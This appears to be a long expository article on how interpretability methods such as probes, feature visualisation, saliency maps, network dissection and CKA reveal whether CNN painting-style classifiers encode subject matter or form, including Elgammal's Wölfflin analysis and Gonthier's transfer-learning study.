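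They then silenced the 300 units most specific to shape, or to texture, or to neither, and measured how much worse the read-out became.

| Units silenced (ImageNet-trained ResNet-50) | Outlining objects | Outlining and naming objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 50.9 |
| 300 shape units | 61.6 | 38.0 |
| 300 texture units | 66.3 | 37.6 |
| 300 remainder units | 62.9 | 40.0 |

The starting scores are lower because this test used a simpler module. Silencing shape units damaged the outlines most, as expected. But when the module also had to name the objects, silencing any of the three groups had nearly the same effect, so the division into shape and texture units explains little about recognition. The test also measured the module's performance rather than the network's own labels, and ResNet-50 may not classify photographs using the same information as the module.

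These results don't map directly onto the distinction between subject matter and form. Islam and colleagues defined shape as an object's silhouette, which in a painting mostly shows what is depicted. Their textures covered the whole picture, so they are more like a painter's handling of paint than an animal's fur. If the ImageNet-trained network devotes more of its representation to such textures than to silhouettes, it encodes at least some of the information needed to recognise form.

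### Wölfflin's pairs inside a style classifier

Elgammal and colleagues made the best-known attempt to find form inside a painting classifier. They trained AlexNet, VGGNet and ResNet to name styles, then tested whether the networks' representations corresponded to Wölfflin's five pairs. They first found the main directions of variation in the representations and only then compared them with art historians' judgements, whereas a probe is trained to find whatever direction best predicts a property.

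The last layers of AlexNet and VGGNet have 4,096 units, enough to separate 20 styles without placing similar paintings near one another. Elgammal and colleagues therefore trained each network, added two narrower layers of 1,024 and 512 units, and trained it further. They hoped that with fewer units, the network would arrange paintings by similarity.

They then applied principal component analysis to the 512 numbers, using a separate collection of 1,485 paintings by 60 artists, dating from 1400 to 2000. This technique finds the axis along which the paintings differ most, then the axis at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. Each painting has a position on each axis. The table shows the effect of the narrow layers on the pretrained networks.

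| Pretrained network | Accuracy without → with narrow layers | Axes needed for 95% of the variation | Variation on the first two axes, with narrow layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.2% → 58.3% | 201 → 9 | 60% |
| VGGNet | 60.1% → 62.8% | 55 → 7 | 67% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 63.7% → 60.2% | 491 → 6 | 74% |

Versions trained from scratch with the narrow layers were less accurate, at 47.2% for AlexNet, 55.2% for VGGNet and 48.0% for a 50-layer ResNet. Elgammal and colleagues' figures show that the large ResNet lost 3.5 points with the narrow layers, although they write that these layers did not reduce accuracy.

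They concluded that a handful of factors explains the variation in style, and called this an intrinsic property of art history. The table gives reason to doubt that it is intrinsic, because the same ResNet needed 491 axes before they added the narrow layers and 6 afterwards, for the same paintings. A classifier with 20 outputs can also use at most 19 directions, so a small number of axes partly reflects how they built and trained the network.

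Art historians had rated 1,000 of the paintings from 1 to 5 on each of Wölfflin's pairs. Elgammal and colleagues correlated these ratings with the paintings' positions on the axes. The direction of an axis is arbitrary, so only the size of the correlation matters, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. In all five networks, the first axis correlated most strongly with plane/recession and the second with linear/painterly.

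| Network with narrow layers | First axis and plane/recession | Second axis and linear/painterly | Angle and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, pretrained | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| AlexNet, from scratch | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| VGGNet, pretrained | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| VGGNet, from scratch | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| ResNet, pretrained | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

The last column comes from plotting the paintings on the first two axes. In AlexNet they form a rough circle in order of date, from the Renaissance at the bottom through the Baroque to Impressionism at the top, then through Cubism to abstract and Pop art. These last two end up back near the Renaissance. A painting's angle on the circle correlates with its date, although the networks were given only style names, not dates or the order of the styles. The pattern largely held for about 62,000 dated WikiArt paintings, where the best single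 axis correlated with date at 0.66 for AlexNet, 0.59 for VGGNet and 0.72 for ResNet.

The correlations with Wölfflin's pairs are too large to be accidents of sampling, and they are more credible because the axes were fixed without reference to the ratings. But they are only moderate. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is 28% for the strongest figure in the table (0.53) and 7% for the weakest (0.26). The 1,000 paintings also come from at most 60 artists, so they are far from 1,000 independent cases. The representation clearly reflected who painted a work, since Henri Rousseau's paintings formed a group of their own in VGGNet. The tables also include no untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen's results make this the most useful comparison to add, because random filters might already separate flat pictures from deep ones.

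A later paper, *AI Art Neural Constellation* (2024), also found these correlations. It reports that style classifiers implicitly learn Wölfflin's principles in their last hidden layer, and that the correlations are stronger for human art than for AI-generated images. For each principle, it used the highest correlation among the first 30 axes, which is a looser test than requiring a match with the first or second axis.

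### Does the first axis follow depth or subject matter?

Elgammal and colleagues recognised that networks pretrained on objects might favour subject matter. They argued that their results "rule out subject matter as a basis for discrimination", because the circle brings Renaissance art, which is mostly religious, close to abstract and Pop art. If the networks had sorted by subject, they reasoned, Renaissance art would be far from the other two. The styles are similar in form, since they all tend to be linear and flat.

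This shows at most that subject matter doesn't determine everything about the first two axes. Those axes hold 60 to 74% of the variation, and the networks could still separate Madonnas from soup cans using the rest. The order by date doesn't favour form either, because subjects also changed over the centuries. Elgammal and colleagues offer another reading of the first axis in AlexNet, which they say seems to separate figurative art from art with distorted figures or none. Distortion is partly a matter of form, but whether a picture depicts anything is a basic difference in subject matter.

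The two readings are hard to separate because abstract paintings are usually flat. An axis that followed only the presence of recognisable objects would correlate with recession too. A partial correlation can help. It removes from both measures whatever a third one can predict, and correlates what is left. For the axis $A$, recession $R$ and figurativeness $F$,

$$r_{AR \cdot F} = \frac{r_{AR} - r_{AF}\, r_{RF}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AF}^2)(1 - r_{RF}^2)}}$$

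Suppose that the axis correlates with recession at 0.50, which is close to the published figure for AlexNet. Elgammal and colleagues don't give the other two correlations, so the values here are invented: 0.70 between the axis and figurativeness, and 0.60 between recession and figurativeness. Then

$$r_{AR \cdot F} = \frac{0.50 - 0.70 \times 0.60}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.49)(1 - 0.36)}} = \frac{0.08}{0.571} \approx 0.14$$

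With these numbers, controlling for figurativeness removes most of the apparent match with Wölfflin. The axis still correlates with figurativeness at about 0.58 after controlling for recession, which suggests that it tracks subject matter. But if the axis correlated with figurativeness at only 0.40, its partial correlation with recession would be about 0.35, and Elgammal and colleagues' reading would hold up fairly well. The published results fit either case. Labeling each of the 1,000 rated paintings as figurative or abstract would be enough to show which is correct.

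Even then, a low partial correlation would need careful interpretation. Flatness is part of what makes many abstract paintings abstract, so controlling for figurativeness may also remove some real sensitivity to form. The ordinary correlation among figurative paintings alone would be a useful second check.

Probing for one concept at a time can be badly misleading. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a convolutional network to classify skin lesions on pictures that never contained a certain artefact, a microscope lens. They then probed it with test sets in which the lens appeared more and more often alongside melanoma. The network couldn't have learned to rely on the lens, but the lens's measured importance rose with the correlation in the test set, to as much as 12% of the total. Their own method, which estimates each concept's share given all the others,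 put the lens below 1% in the last two layers. In simulations, it also did better than partial correlations on layers with many units. For a single output number, as with one axis, a measure based on partial correlation did slightly better, so the simple formula should be adequate for Elgammal and colleagues' data.

Their fourth and fifth axes provide better evidence for form than the first. In AlexNet these axes separate the Renaissance from the Baroque, and both periods are figurative, so the presence of objects can't explain the difference. The fifth axis correlates with the contrasts Wölfflin drew between the two periods: relative/absolute clarity (0.36), multiplicity/unity (0.30), closed/open form (0.28) and linear/painterly (0.16). The correlations are weak, and subjects did change between the periods, though painters in both produced many saints and Madonnas.

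In every network, one of the first five axes matched none of Wölfflin's pairs. The clearest case is an axis from a second analysis of AlexNet, which allowed for curved patterns in the representation. This axis separates Impressionism from Post-Impressionism, and its correlation with each of the five pairs is close to zero. Elgammal and colleagues take this as a limit of Wölfflin's theory, which he developed for earlier art. The axis might reflect a formal property that the pairs leave out, such as colour saturation. It might also reflect subject matter, if the Impressionists in the collection painted more rivers and the Post-Impressionists more portraits and still lifes. The historians rated the paintings only on Wölfflin's pairs, so we can't tell from their ratings which explanation is right.

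## What do pictures of a network's features show, and can they be trusted?

A probe can find only properties that somebody has labelled, so it cannot help interpret an axis like the one in Elgammal and colleagues' AlexNet that matched none of Wölfflin's pairs. In such cases researchers often make pictures that activate part of the network and examine them.

### How researchers make the pictures

Feature visualisation computes a picture that excites one channel as strongly as possible. Let $a_c(x)$ be the average response of channel $c$ across the picture $x$. The researcher starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect $a_c$, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it:

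$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial a_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the researcher may repeat the step thousands of times. The calculation resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. For a first-layer filter, unlike a deeper channel, the result is known in advance, because the patch that activates the filter most at a given contrast is a copy of the filter.

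Without constraints, the process usually produces fine-grained noise that activates the channel strongly but means nothing to a viewer. Researchers therefore shift or blur the picture between steps, or penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Some search only among pictures that a separate image-generating network can produce. With such constraints, the picture for a water-lily detector should show pads and petals repeated across it. The picture for a detector of broken brushwork should show short dabs and no object, though a viewer might mistake the dabs for grass or fur.

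The same ambiguity affects the simplest filters. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) used a frozen VGGNet to classify artworks by style. They say its first-layer filters capture line orientations and brush strokes, and its higher layers capture shapes and objects. But a filter only three pixels wide would respond in much the same way to a stroke, a twig and the edge of a sleeve.

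A simpler method is to collect the real images that activate a channel most. The researcher passes thousands of pictures through the network, ranks them by the channel's highest response, and crops the top few to the region responsible. A lily detector's top images should show lilies painted with all kinds of brushwork, from smooth to broken, while a brushwork detector's should show different subjects, such as skies, faces and haystacks, painted with the same kind of stroke. The method can tell the two detectors apart only if the collection contains both kinds of picture. If every lily in it is by Monet, the two detectors may have the same top images.

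Heat maps concern one decision about one picture. Grad-CAM, a common method, starts from the maps of the last convolutional layer. For each channel $c$ it calculates how much the score $z_k$ for style $k$ would rise if the channel's response $A_{c,i}$ rose slightly, averaged over the $N$ positions $i$. It then uses these averages to weight the maps and adds them up:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A_{c,i}}, \qquad H_i = \max\Big(0, \sum_c \alpha_c A_{c,i}\Big)$$

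Positions with a high $H_i$ appear as bright areas over the picture. If a network relies on lilies, the lilies should be bright. If it relies on brushwork, the areas with the most pronounced strokes should be brightest, and in a Monet those may well be the lilies too. Similarly, a highlighted face may matter because it is a face or because of how the painter modelled the cheek. A heat map shows where the evidence is, but the viewer has to guess what that evidence is. The maps are also coarse. ResNet-50's last layer has 7 × 7 positions, so neighbouring positions are nearly 30 centimetres apart on a two-metre canvas.

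### What viewers can predict from them

If pictures of a channel are informative, people who have seen them should be able to predict its behaviour. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with Inception V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Participants studied reference images for a channel, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly.

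Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images from feature visualisation, where guessing would give 50%. With real images that excited the channel, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. When they saw only one reference image, they were right 65% of the time with synthetic images and 73% with real ones. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than the others, and participants did not do significantly better on channels chosen for being easy to interpret. The samples were small (10 participants in the first experiment and 23 in the second), but the second experiment replicated the main result.

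Feature visualisation is therefore informative, though less so than example photographs. Borowski and colleagues also made the task as easy as they could by taking the two photographs from the extremes of the channel's activation range. The task would not settle whether a channel responds to subject matter or form. If one viewer thinks a channel detects lilies and another thinks it detects broken strokes, both will choose a Monet lily pond over a smoothly painted interior. A useful version for paintings would offer a smoothly painted lily pond and a street in broken strokes.

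### Heat maps that ignore the network

A heat map can look convincing while containing almost no information about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so an informative map should change. Maps from plain gradients (how much each pixel affects the score) and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not, however much of the network was random. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the score back to the pixels, and its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that involves no training.

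Two other methods gave mixed results. Their maps of a bird still looked like a bird after several blocks of the network were given random weights, but the signs of the values, which mark evidence for or against the label, were no longer related to the original signs. In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

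A map that traces edges regardless of the network would be particularly misleading for paintings. It would outline the figures in a Baroque altarpiece, and a scholar might conclude that the classifier relied on the figures, or on Baroque drawing. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites Yona and Greenfeld's demonstration that the check's result depends on the distribution of the pictures, so it shouldn't be the only basis for comparing methods. Passing the check also doesn't resolve the ambiguity about the highlighted face.

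### Visualisations that show the wrong thing

A different weakness of feature visualisation is that a network can be altered so that its visualisations no longer match its behaviour. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) did this to Inception V1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They added a small classifier that could distinguish photographs from synthetic images with over 99% accuracy, and used it as a switch. One altered unit responded to feathers when given a photograph, but during feature visualisation the switch connected it to a doughnut unit, so the picture showed a doughnut. Altering every unit in the last layer reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also used a second method to make the visualisations of all 512 channels in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy.

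The second trick works because feature visualisations excite channels far more strongly than natural images do. That is a reason to doubt visualisations of ordinary networks too, even though anyone is unlikely to sabotage a painting classifier this way. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made visualisations for the output classes of an unaltered Inception V1, fed them back in, and compared the activations at each layer with those from photographs. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The test used visualisations of whole classes, so it doesn't show that visualisations of a middle-layer channel are equally unlike natural images.

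They also proved a general limit. Even a perfect visualisation gives only the picture at which a channel's response peaks (and, if the researcher also minimises, the one at which it bottoms out). That says little about the responses in between. Take two invented channels, with $p$ for how pond-like a picture is and $b$ for how broken its brushwork is, both from 0 to 1:

$$a_1 = 0.9p + 0.1b, \qquad a_2 = 0.1p + 0.9b$$

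Both channels peak at 1 for a pond painted in broken strokes and fall to 0 for a smoothly painted picture without a pond, so their visualisations could be identical. A smoothly painted pond produces 0.9 in the first channel and 0.1 in the second, which shows that the first mainly detects subject and the second mainly detects brushwork. Telling them apart requires testing pictures that have a pond or broken strokes but not both.

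### Illustrations of machine vision

Offert and Bell (2020), drawing on computer science and visual studies, object to the constraints that make visualisations legible. They argue that the unconstrained noise is closer to what the network responds to, and that each constraint that makes it look more like a picture moves it further away. In their view, the finished images illustrate machine vision for human eyes, and we should not treat them as records of it. They call the images "technical metapictures", pictures about how a machine sees.

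The researcher's choice of constraint could bias these pictures towards subject matter, independently of the network. Blurring and smoothing remove fine detail, which is where most brushwork would appear. An image generator trained on photographs of objects can produce little except pictures of objects.

The noise is not obviously the more accurate record, however. A painting classifier never receives such noise in ordinary use, so its response may reveal little about how it handles a Monet. Borowski and colleagues' participants also did much better than chance with constrained images, so the constraints can't have removed everything that matters.

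Offert and Bell think the images are useful for finding biases in a dataset if people interpret them with this limit in mind. They visualised the output classes of a network trained on ImageNet. The image for "fence" contained the mesh of a fence and what looked like people behind it. They checked the 1,300 training photographs for the class and found a few that showed people confined behind fences. The image for "sunglasses" contained parts of faces and reflected landscapes, which they at first mistook for deserts. The training photographs included many close-ups with the surroundings mirrored in the lenses.

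In each case, researchers formed a hypothesis from the visualisation, then confirmed or corrected it using the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using visualisations to explore and other methods to confirm. If the image for "Impressionism" seemed to contain ponds, a researcher could count the paintings of ponds under each style label and then test the network on Realist paintings of ponds. This is a fair defence of visualisation, but researchers won't form or test a hypothesis about a brushwork feature that leaves no visible trace in the image.

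### Counting the detectors

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's judgement with a measurement. They combined several collections of photographs in which people had labelled regions by object, part, scene, material or texture, and a program had assigned each pixel one of eleven colours. They passed the photographs through a network and marked where each channel responded most strongly, setting the threshold so that only 0.5% of all positions exceeded it. If $M_c$ is the region marked for channel $c$ and $L_q$ is the region labelled with concept $q$, the score is their overlap divided by their combined area, summed over the photographs:

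$$\text{IoU}_{c,q} = \frac{\sum |M_c \cap L_q|}{\sum |M_c \cup L_q|}$$

A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04, which is a lenient standard. If the two regions are equal in size, an overlap covering 8% of each is enough, so most of a "dog detector's" strong responses may be outside the dogs.

The method lets researchers count how many channels respond to subject matter and how many to form. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest counts by layer, for an AlexNet trained to name 205 kinds of scene. The labels behind these counts came from people who described the image patches that activated each channel most, and they served as a check on the automatic labels.

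| Layer | Channels | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene | No agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 39 |
| 2 | 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 | 130 |
| 3 | 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 | 137 |
| 4 | 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 | 126 |
| 5 | 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 | 62 |

In the first layer, 55 of the 57 interpretable channels respond to colour or texture. In the last layer, 151 of the 194 respond to objects, parts or scenes. A style classifier built on the last layer of such a network would receive mostly information about subject matter, and some about colour and texture.

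The training task changes the counts. Networks trained to name scenes contain more distinct detectors than networks trained to name objects, perhaps because a scene consists of many objects. Networks that learn without human labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, have many texture detectors but few object detectors. One that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input had no colour. Bau and colleagues suggest that channels come to represent whatever the task requires. If so, a network trained from scratch on styles might have more channels for form, and more for subject matter wherever subject matter predicts the label. (Researchers have found channels for drapery and mountains in painting classifiers.)

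However, a channel's label can be misleading. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an object-trained AlexNet to name scenes, 139 of its 256 last-layer channels kept their labels and 117 changed. Of the 117, 96 kept a similar shape, texture or colour, and only 13 kept a similar type of object. One channel labelled as a white-dog detector became a waterfall detector. It may have been responding to a ragged white patch all along, in which case the label "white dog" was too specific.

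The counts also depend heavily on the vocabulary, which has 584 objects, 468 scenes and 234 parts, but only 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours, and nothing for brushwork, light or composition. A channel tuned to thick paint would receive the nearest texture label or none. Automatic texture labels are also unreliable. In AlexNet's last layer, human raters accepted only 39% of them, compared with 96% of the labels people had written.

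The scoring rule even undercounts detectors of common colours. A channel's marked region covers 0.5% of positions, so its score for a colour that covers a share $s$ of all pixels can't exceed about $0.005/s$. If the colour covers more than an eighth of the pixels, a perfect detector would score below the 0.04 threshold and not be counted. Automatic counts therefore probably understate form.

The counts also miss some of what the layer encodes. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing each channel with a weighted combination of all of them. The number of distinct detectors fell by 80%, even though no information was lost, since a later layer could undo the rotation exactly. A style classifier with few brushwork detectors may still encode brushwork in combinations of channels, where a probe could find it.

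### Does the network use the detectors?

Researchers test whether a network uses the features its channels detect by switching those channels off. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a VGGNet trained to name 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer had detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The four channels that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting those four to zero reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing would give 50%). Setting the 20 most important channels for "ski resort" to zero reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy across all 365 scenes hardly changed (53.3% to 52.6%).

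This contradicts an earlier suggestion that channels highly selective for one class are unimportant or even harmful. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had already questioned that suggestion, after finding that removing a single channel could cause a huge drop in accuracy for one class. A researcher could easily adapt the experiment to paintings by switching off a style classifier's object detectors, then an equal number of its colour and texture detectors, and comparing how much accuracy falls for each style. The comparison would be fair only if each channel detected a single kind of feature.

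### Does a channel have one meaning?

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Dreyer and colleagues found a unit near the end of ResNet-50 that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars, an example cited in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). The usual explanation is superposition, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes: when a network has more features to represent than channels, several features share a channel. Sharing can make the images that activate a unit most strongly especially misleading, because they depend on the collection searched. If the collection contained only hunting scenes, the unit would appear to respond only to boars.

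Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure how common this is in ResNet-50. For each channel, they took the 50 image patches that excited it most and scored how cleanly the patches split into groups with different meanings. One late channel's patches were divided about evenly between upright, column-like structures and foliage, while another channel responded to dog faces throughout. Channels in the last stage scored higher on average than those in the stage before, which suggests that meanings mix more in the layers closest to the output.

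That trend calls for caution, and the ranking is less convincing than the individual examples. The score is higher for groups that match object classes, and late channels respond to objects more than early ones do. Part of the score compares the patches with a randomly rotated copy of themselves, but rotation leaves every distance between patches unchanged, so the comparison can't show what grouping would arise by chance. When Gupta and Kumar used a different model to judge whether the groups had distinct meanings, its judgements correlated with the original model's at only 0.21.

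*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a large study with human viewers in which larger models and datasets did not make single units easier to interpret. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They compared independently trained vision transformers and identified units that responded alike in different models. When the number of units increased tenfold, the number of these shared units increased only about three- to fivefold, so they made up a smaller share of the total. The researchers then showed GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model, each unit's top 20 images and asked whether the responses reflected a single visual feature. As models grew, the proportion that passed rose among shared units and fell among the rest.

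Dravid and colleagues didn't test convolutional networks, but their matching procedure could be tried on painting classifiers. A researcher could train two style networks from scratch, starting from different random weights, and first interpret the channels that appear in both. Fine-tuning both networks from the same ImageNet weights wouldn't work, because they would inherit many of the same channels.

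## Does training first on photographs of objects tilt the features towards content?

Most painting classifiers reuse channels from a network trained to name objects in photographs. A photograph of a cat is labelled "cat" whether the light is warm or cold, the focus sharp or soft, and the cat in the middle or at the edge. A network that responds to all these photographs alike will make fewer mistakes on new ones, so training rewards it for ignoring light, focus and placement, which are much of what art historians call form. Researchers often add mirrored copies and random crops to the training pictures, which also rewards the network for ignoring how a picture is framed.

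A style classifier first trained on photographs of objects may start out sensitive to what a picture depicts and insensitive to how it is painted. Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with artificial pictures give this some support, because training on one task suppressed features irrelevant to that task. They also compared whole representations and found that a trained network resembled an untrained one more than it resembled a network trained on a different task. Learning to name shapes therefore does not prepare a network neutrally for learning to name textures.

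However, training on photographs of objects suppressed form only partially. A network needs edges and colours to find an object, so its early layers must keep them. Those layers can also detect brushstrokes that remain visible after the picture is shrunk, because brushstrokes are made up of small edges. Some object labels depend on colour or surface, as with lemons and limes. Fine-tuning can then change the later layers.

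### What fine-tuning on paintings changes

Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020), in *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks*, examined how far training first on photographs of objects tilts the features towards content. They compared four ways of training Inception V1 to name 25 styles, using a version of WikiArt with 80,000 images.

| Starting weights | Layers trained on paintings | Accuracy |
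|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Final layer only | 30.95% |
| Random | All | 45.29% |
| ImageNet in the early layers, random above | All but the early layers | 50.35% |
| ImageNet | All | 55.18% |

The frozen ImageNet features did worst by a wide margin. Gonthier and colleagues suggest that these features may be too specific to objects, but also that a single new layer may be too small to use them well.

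They then made feature visualisations before and after fine-tuning, and collected the 100 paintings that activated each channel most strongly. The early layers hardly changed. An earlier study of nearly monochrome drawings did find changes there, so this result may hold only for pictures whose colours and edges are fairly close to those of photographs. In the middle layers, some channels became detectors of red and blue drapery, blue mountains or the pediments of houses. The pediment detector had started as something like a flower detector. Another channel, which already responded to arches, came to respond to larger ones, and 46 of its top 100 paintings stayed the same. Near the output, channels grouped pictures by style. One responded mostly to Japanese ukiyo-e prints and paintings and another to Renaissance works, but their visualisations did not show what the pictures had in common.

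Drapery, mountains and pediments are subject matter, though the blue of the mountains may not be, since painters often make distant hills blue to suggest depth. The network in the third row of the table also developed a drapery detector, even though its middle layers started from random weights. Training on style labels can evidently produce subject detectors without object detectors to build on, at least when the early filters come from photographs.

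Gonthier and colleagues found the middle and upper channels of the network trained from scratch much harder to interpret, even where a channel responded mainly to one style. This doesn't show that the channels detect form, because a channel that responds to a confused mixture of subjects could be as hard to interpret as one that responds to brushwork.

What each channel learns to detect also depends partly on chance. Gonthier and colleagues fine-tuned the network twice under each of five training schemes and compared the same channel across the runs. It detected houses in one run, flowers in another, and a mixture or more abstract patterns in others. Even two runs with the same settings could produce quite different detectors, so a list of detectors from a single network is weak evidence about painting classifiers in general.

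### Measuring the change with centred kernel alignment

To measure how far fine-tuning moves a whole layer, Gonthier and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The researcher passes the same pictures through both networks and writes the activations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each picture and a column for each channel. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version of the measure is

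$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator grows when channels in one network vary together with channels in the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that this is the same as asking whether the two networks treat the same pairs of pictures as similar. The result runs from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (the same pattern of similarities), and doesn't depend on the order of the channels or their overall scale. When they compared networks trained on different datasets, the early layers were alike and the later ones were not.

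Gonthier and colleagues found the same trend with depth. CKA between the ImageNet network and its version fine-tuned on WikiArt fell towards the output and averaged 0.77. The average was about 0.9 after fine-tuning on two much smaller collections of paintings. Fine-tuning also changed the weights little. The filters in a layer moved an average of 1.26 units from their ImageNet values, compared with 8.13 units from random starting values in the network trained from scratch.

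CKA can't show that a fine-tuned style classifier is still mostly an object recogniser, because it gives most weight to whatever varies most. For example, suppose a pond and a street are each painted once in broken strokes and once smoothly, giving four pictures. Network A has one channel, which is +1 for ponds and −1 for streets. Network B has a channel for subject with values of ±2 and another for brushwork with values of ±1. Their CKA is 0.97, although a probe could read brushwork perfectly from B and not at all from A. If fine-tuning then swapped the two strengths in B, so that brushwork became ±2 and subject ±1, the CKA between B before and after would be only 0.47, although a probe could read exactly the same information from both versions.

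A value of 0.77 therefore measures how much the features changed, but not whether they changed towards form. Gonthier and colleagues also averaged each channel over the whole picture before comparing networks, which hides most changes in how a network represents composition.

CKA values also depend on the number of pictures. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that uncorrected CKA is high even between tables of random numbers when channels far outnumber pictures. This is probably a minor problem here, because averaging over positions keeps the number of channels low. But *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA needed about 10,000 ImageNet pictures to stabilise. Neither of the smaller painting collections has that many, so small differences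 between the values for those collections deserve little weight.

### Training on styles can improve the recognition of subjects

In the most informative experiment in their paper, Gonthier and colleagues reversed the usual order. They took networks already trained on style labels and tested how well the networks could learn to recognise subjects in two collections. IconArt has 5,955 paintings with seven iconographic labels, such as angels and the Crucifixion, and Paintings has 8,629 British pictures labelled with ten common kinds of object. The scores are mean average precision, where 100 is perfect.

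| Training before the subject task | Use of the network | IconArt | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Frozen | 53.2 | 56.0 |
| ImageNet, then styles | Frozen | 54.4 | 52.4 |
| ImageNet | Fine-tuned | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| ImageNet, then styles | Fine-tuned | 67.4 | 65.6 |
| Early layers from ImageNet, the rest from styles | Fine-tuned | 59.4 | 59.6 |
| Styles only | Fine-tuned | 50.1 | 49.1 |

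On IconArt, training the network on style names first raised its score for recognising subjects by 8.2 points. One explanation is that style training builds subject detectors because subjects help to predict styles. The visualisations are consistent with this. After training on styles alone, the network had a channel that responded to nudes, which could be used directly for the IconArt task. It also had a detector for blue drapery, which is useful for finding the Virgin Mary. Fine-tuning on IconArt sharpened this detector, which never appeared when the network was fine-tuned on IconArt straight from ImageNet.

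A more mundane explanation is that style training adapts the network to paint, faded colours and old-fashioned figures, whatever they depict. The frozen scores are slight evidence for this. If style training had produced subject detectors, a new final layer should have been able to use them without changes to the rest of the network, yet the frozen score on IconArt rose by only 1.2 points. Nearly all the benefit appeared after the network had trained further on the subjects.

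But familiarity with paintings should help with any subject, and on the Paintings collection the score after fine-tuning rose by only 0.8 points, while the frozen score fell by 3.6. Style training may preserve information about subjects that predict style and lose information about others, which would explain the difference between the collections. Crucifixions and angels are much more common in some periods than in others. The everyday objects in the British pictures are closer to ImageNet's classes, and many of them are probably weak predictors of style. Confounding could also work in the opposite direction. A channel that responds to the form of early Renaissance painting would help to find Madonnas, because so many paintings from that period are of Madonnas. Comparing the score for each subject with how strongly that subject predicts style would help to separate these explanations.

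Results on musical instruments are harder to explain by familiarity. In *Transfer Learning with Style Transfer between the Photorealistic and Artistic Domain*, Banar, Sabatelli and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell lutes, harps and violins apart in works of art. A network pretrained on ImageNet alone outperformed one also trained on the collection of the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam in every comparison they made. The extra training on art lowered performance, presumably because the museum's labels were unrelated to what distinguishes a lute from a harp.

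The same study also has some evidence for familiarity. When Banar and colleagues added copies of the training pictures repainted in the styles of other artworks, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 77.2%. But just shifting the pictures sideways or up and down raised it to 78.5%, so much of the benefit may have come from having more varied pictures of any kind. With photographs of instruments as the extra material, repainting helped more than any other single alteration, but only by about one point.

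### Do other starting points work better?

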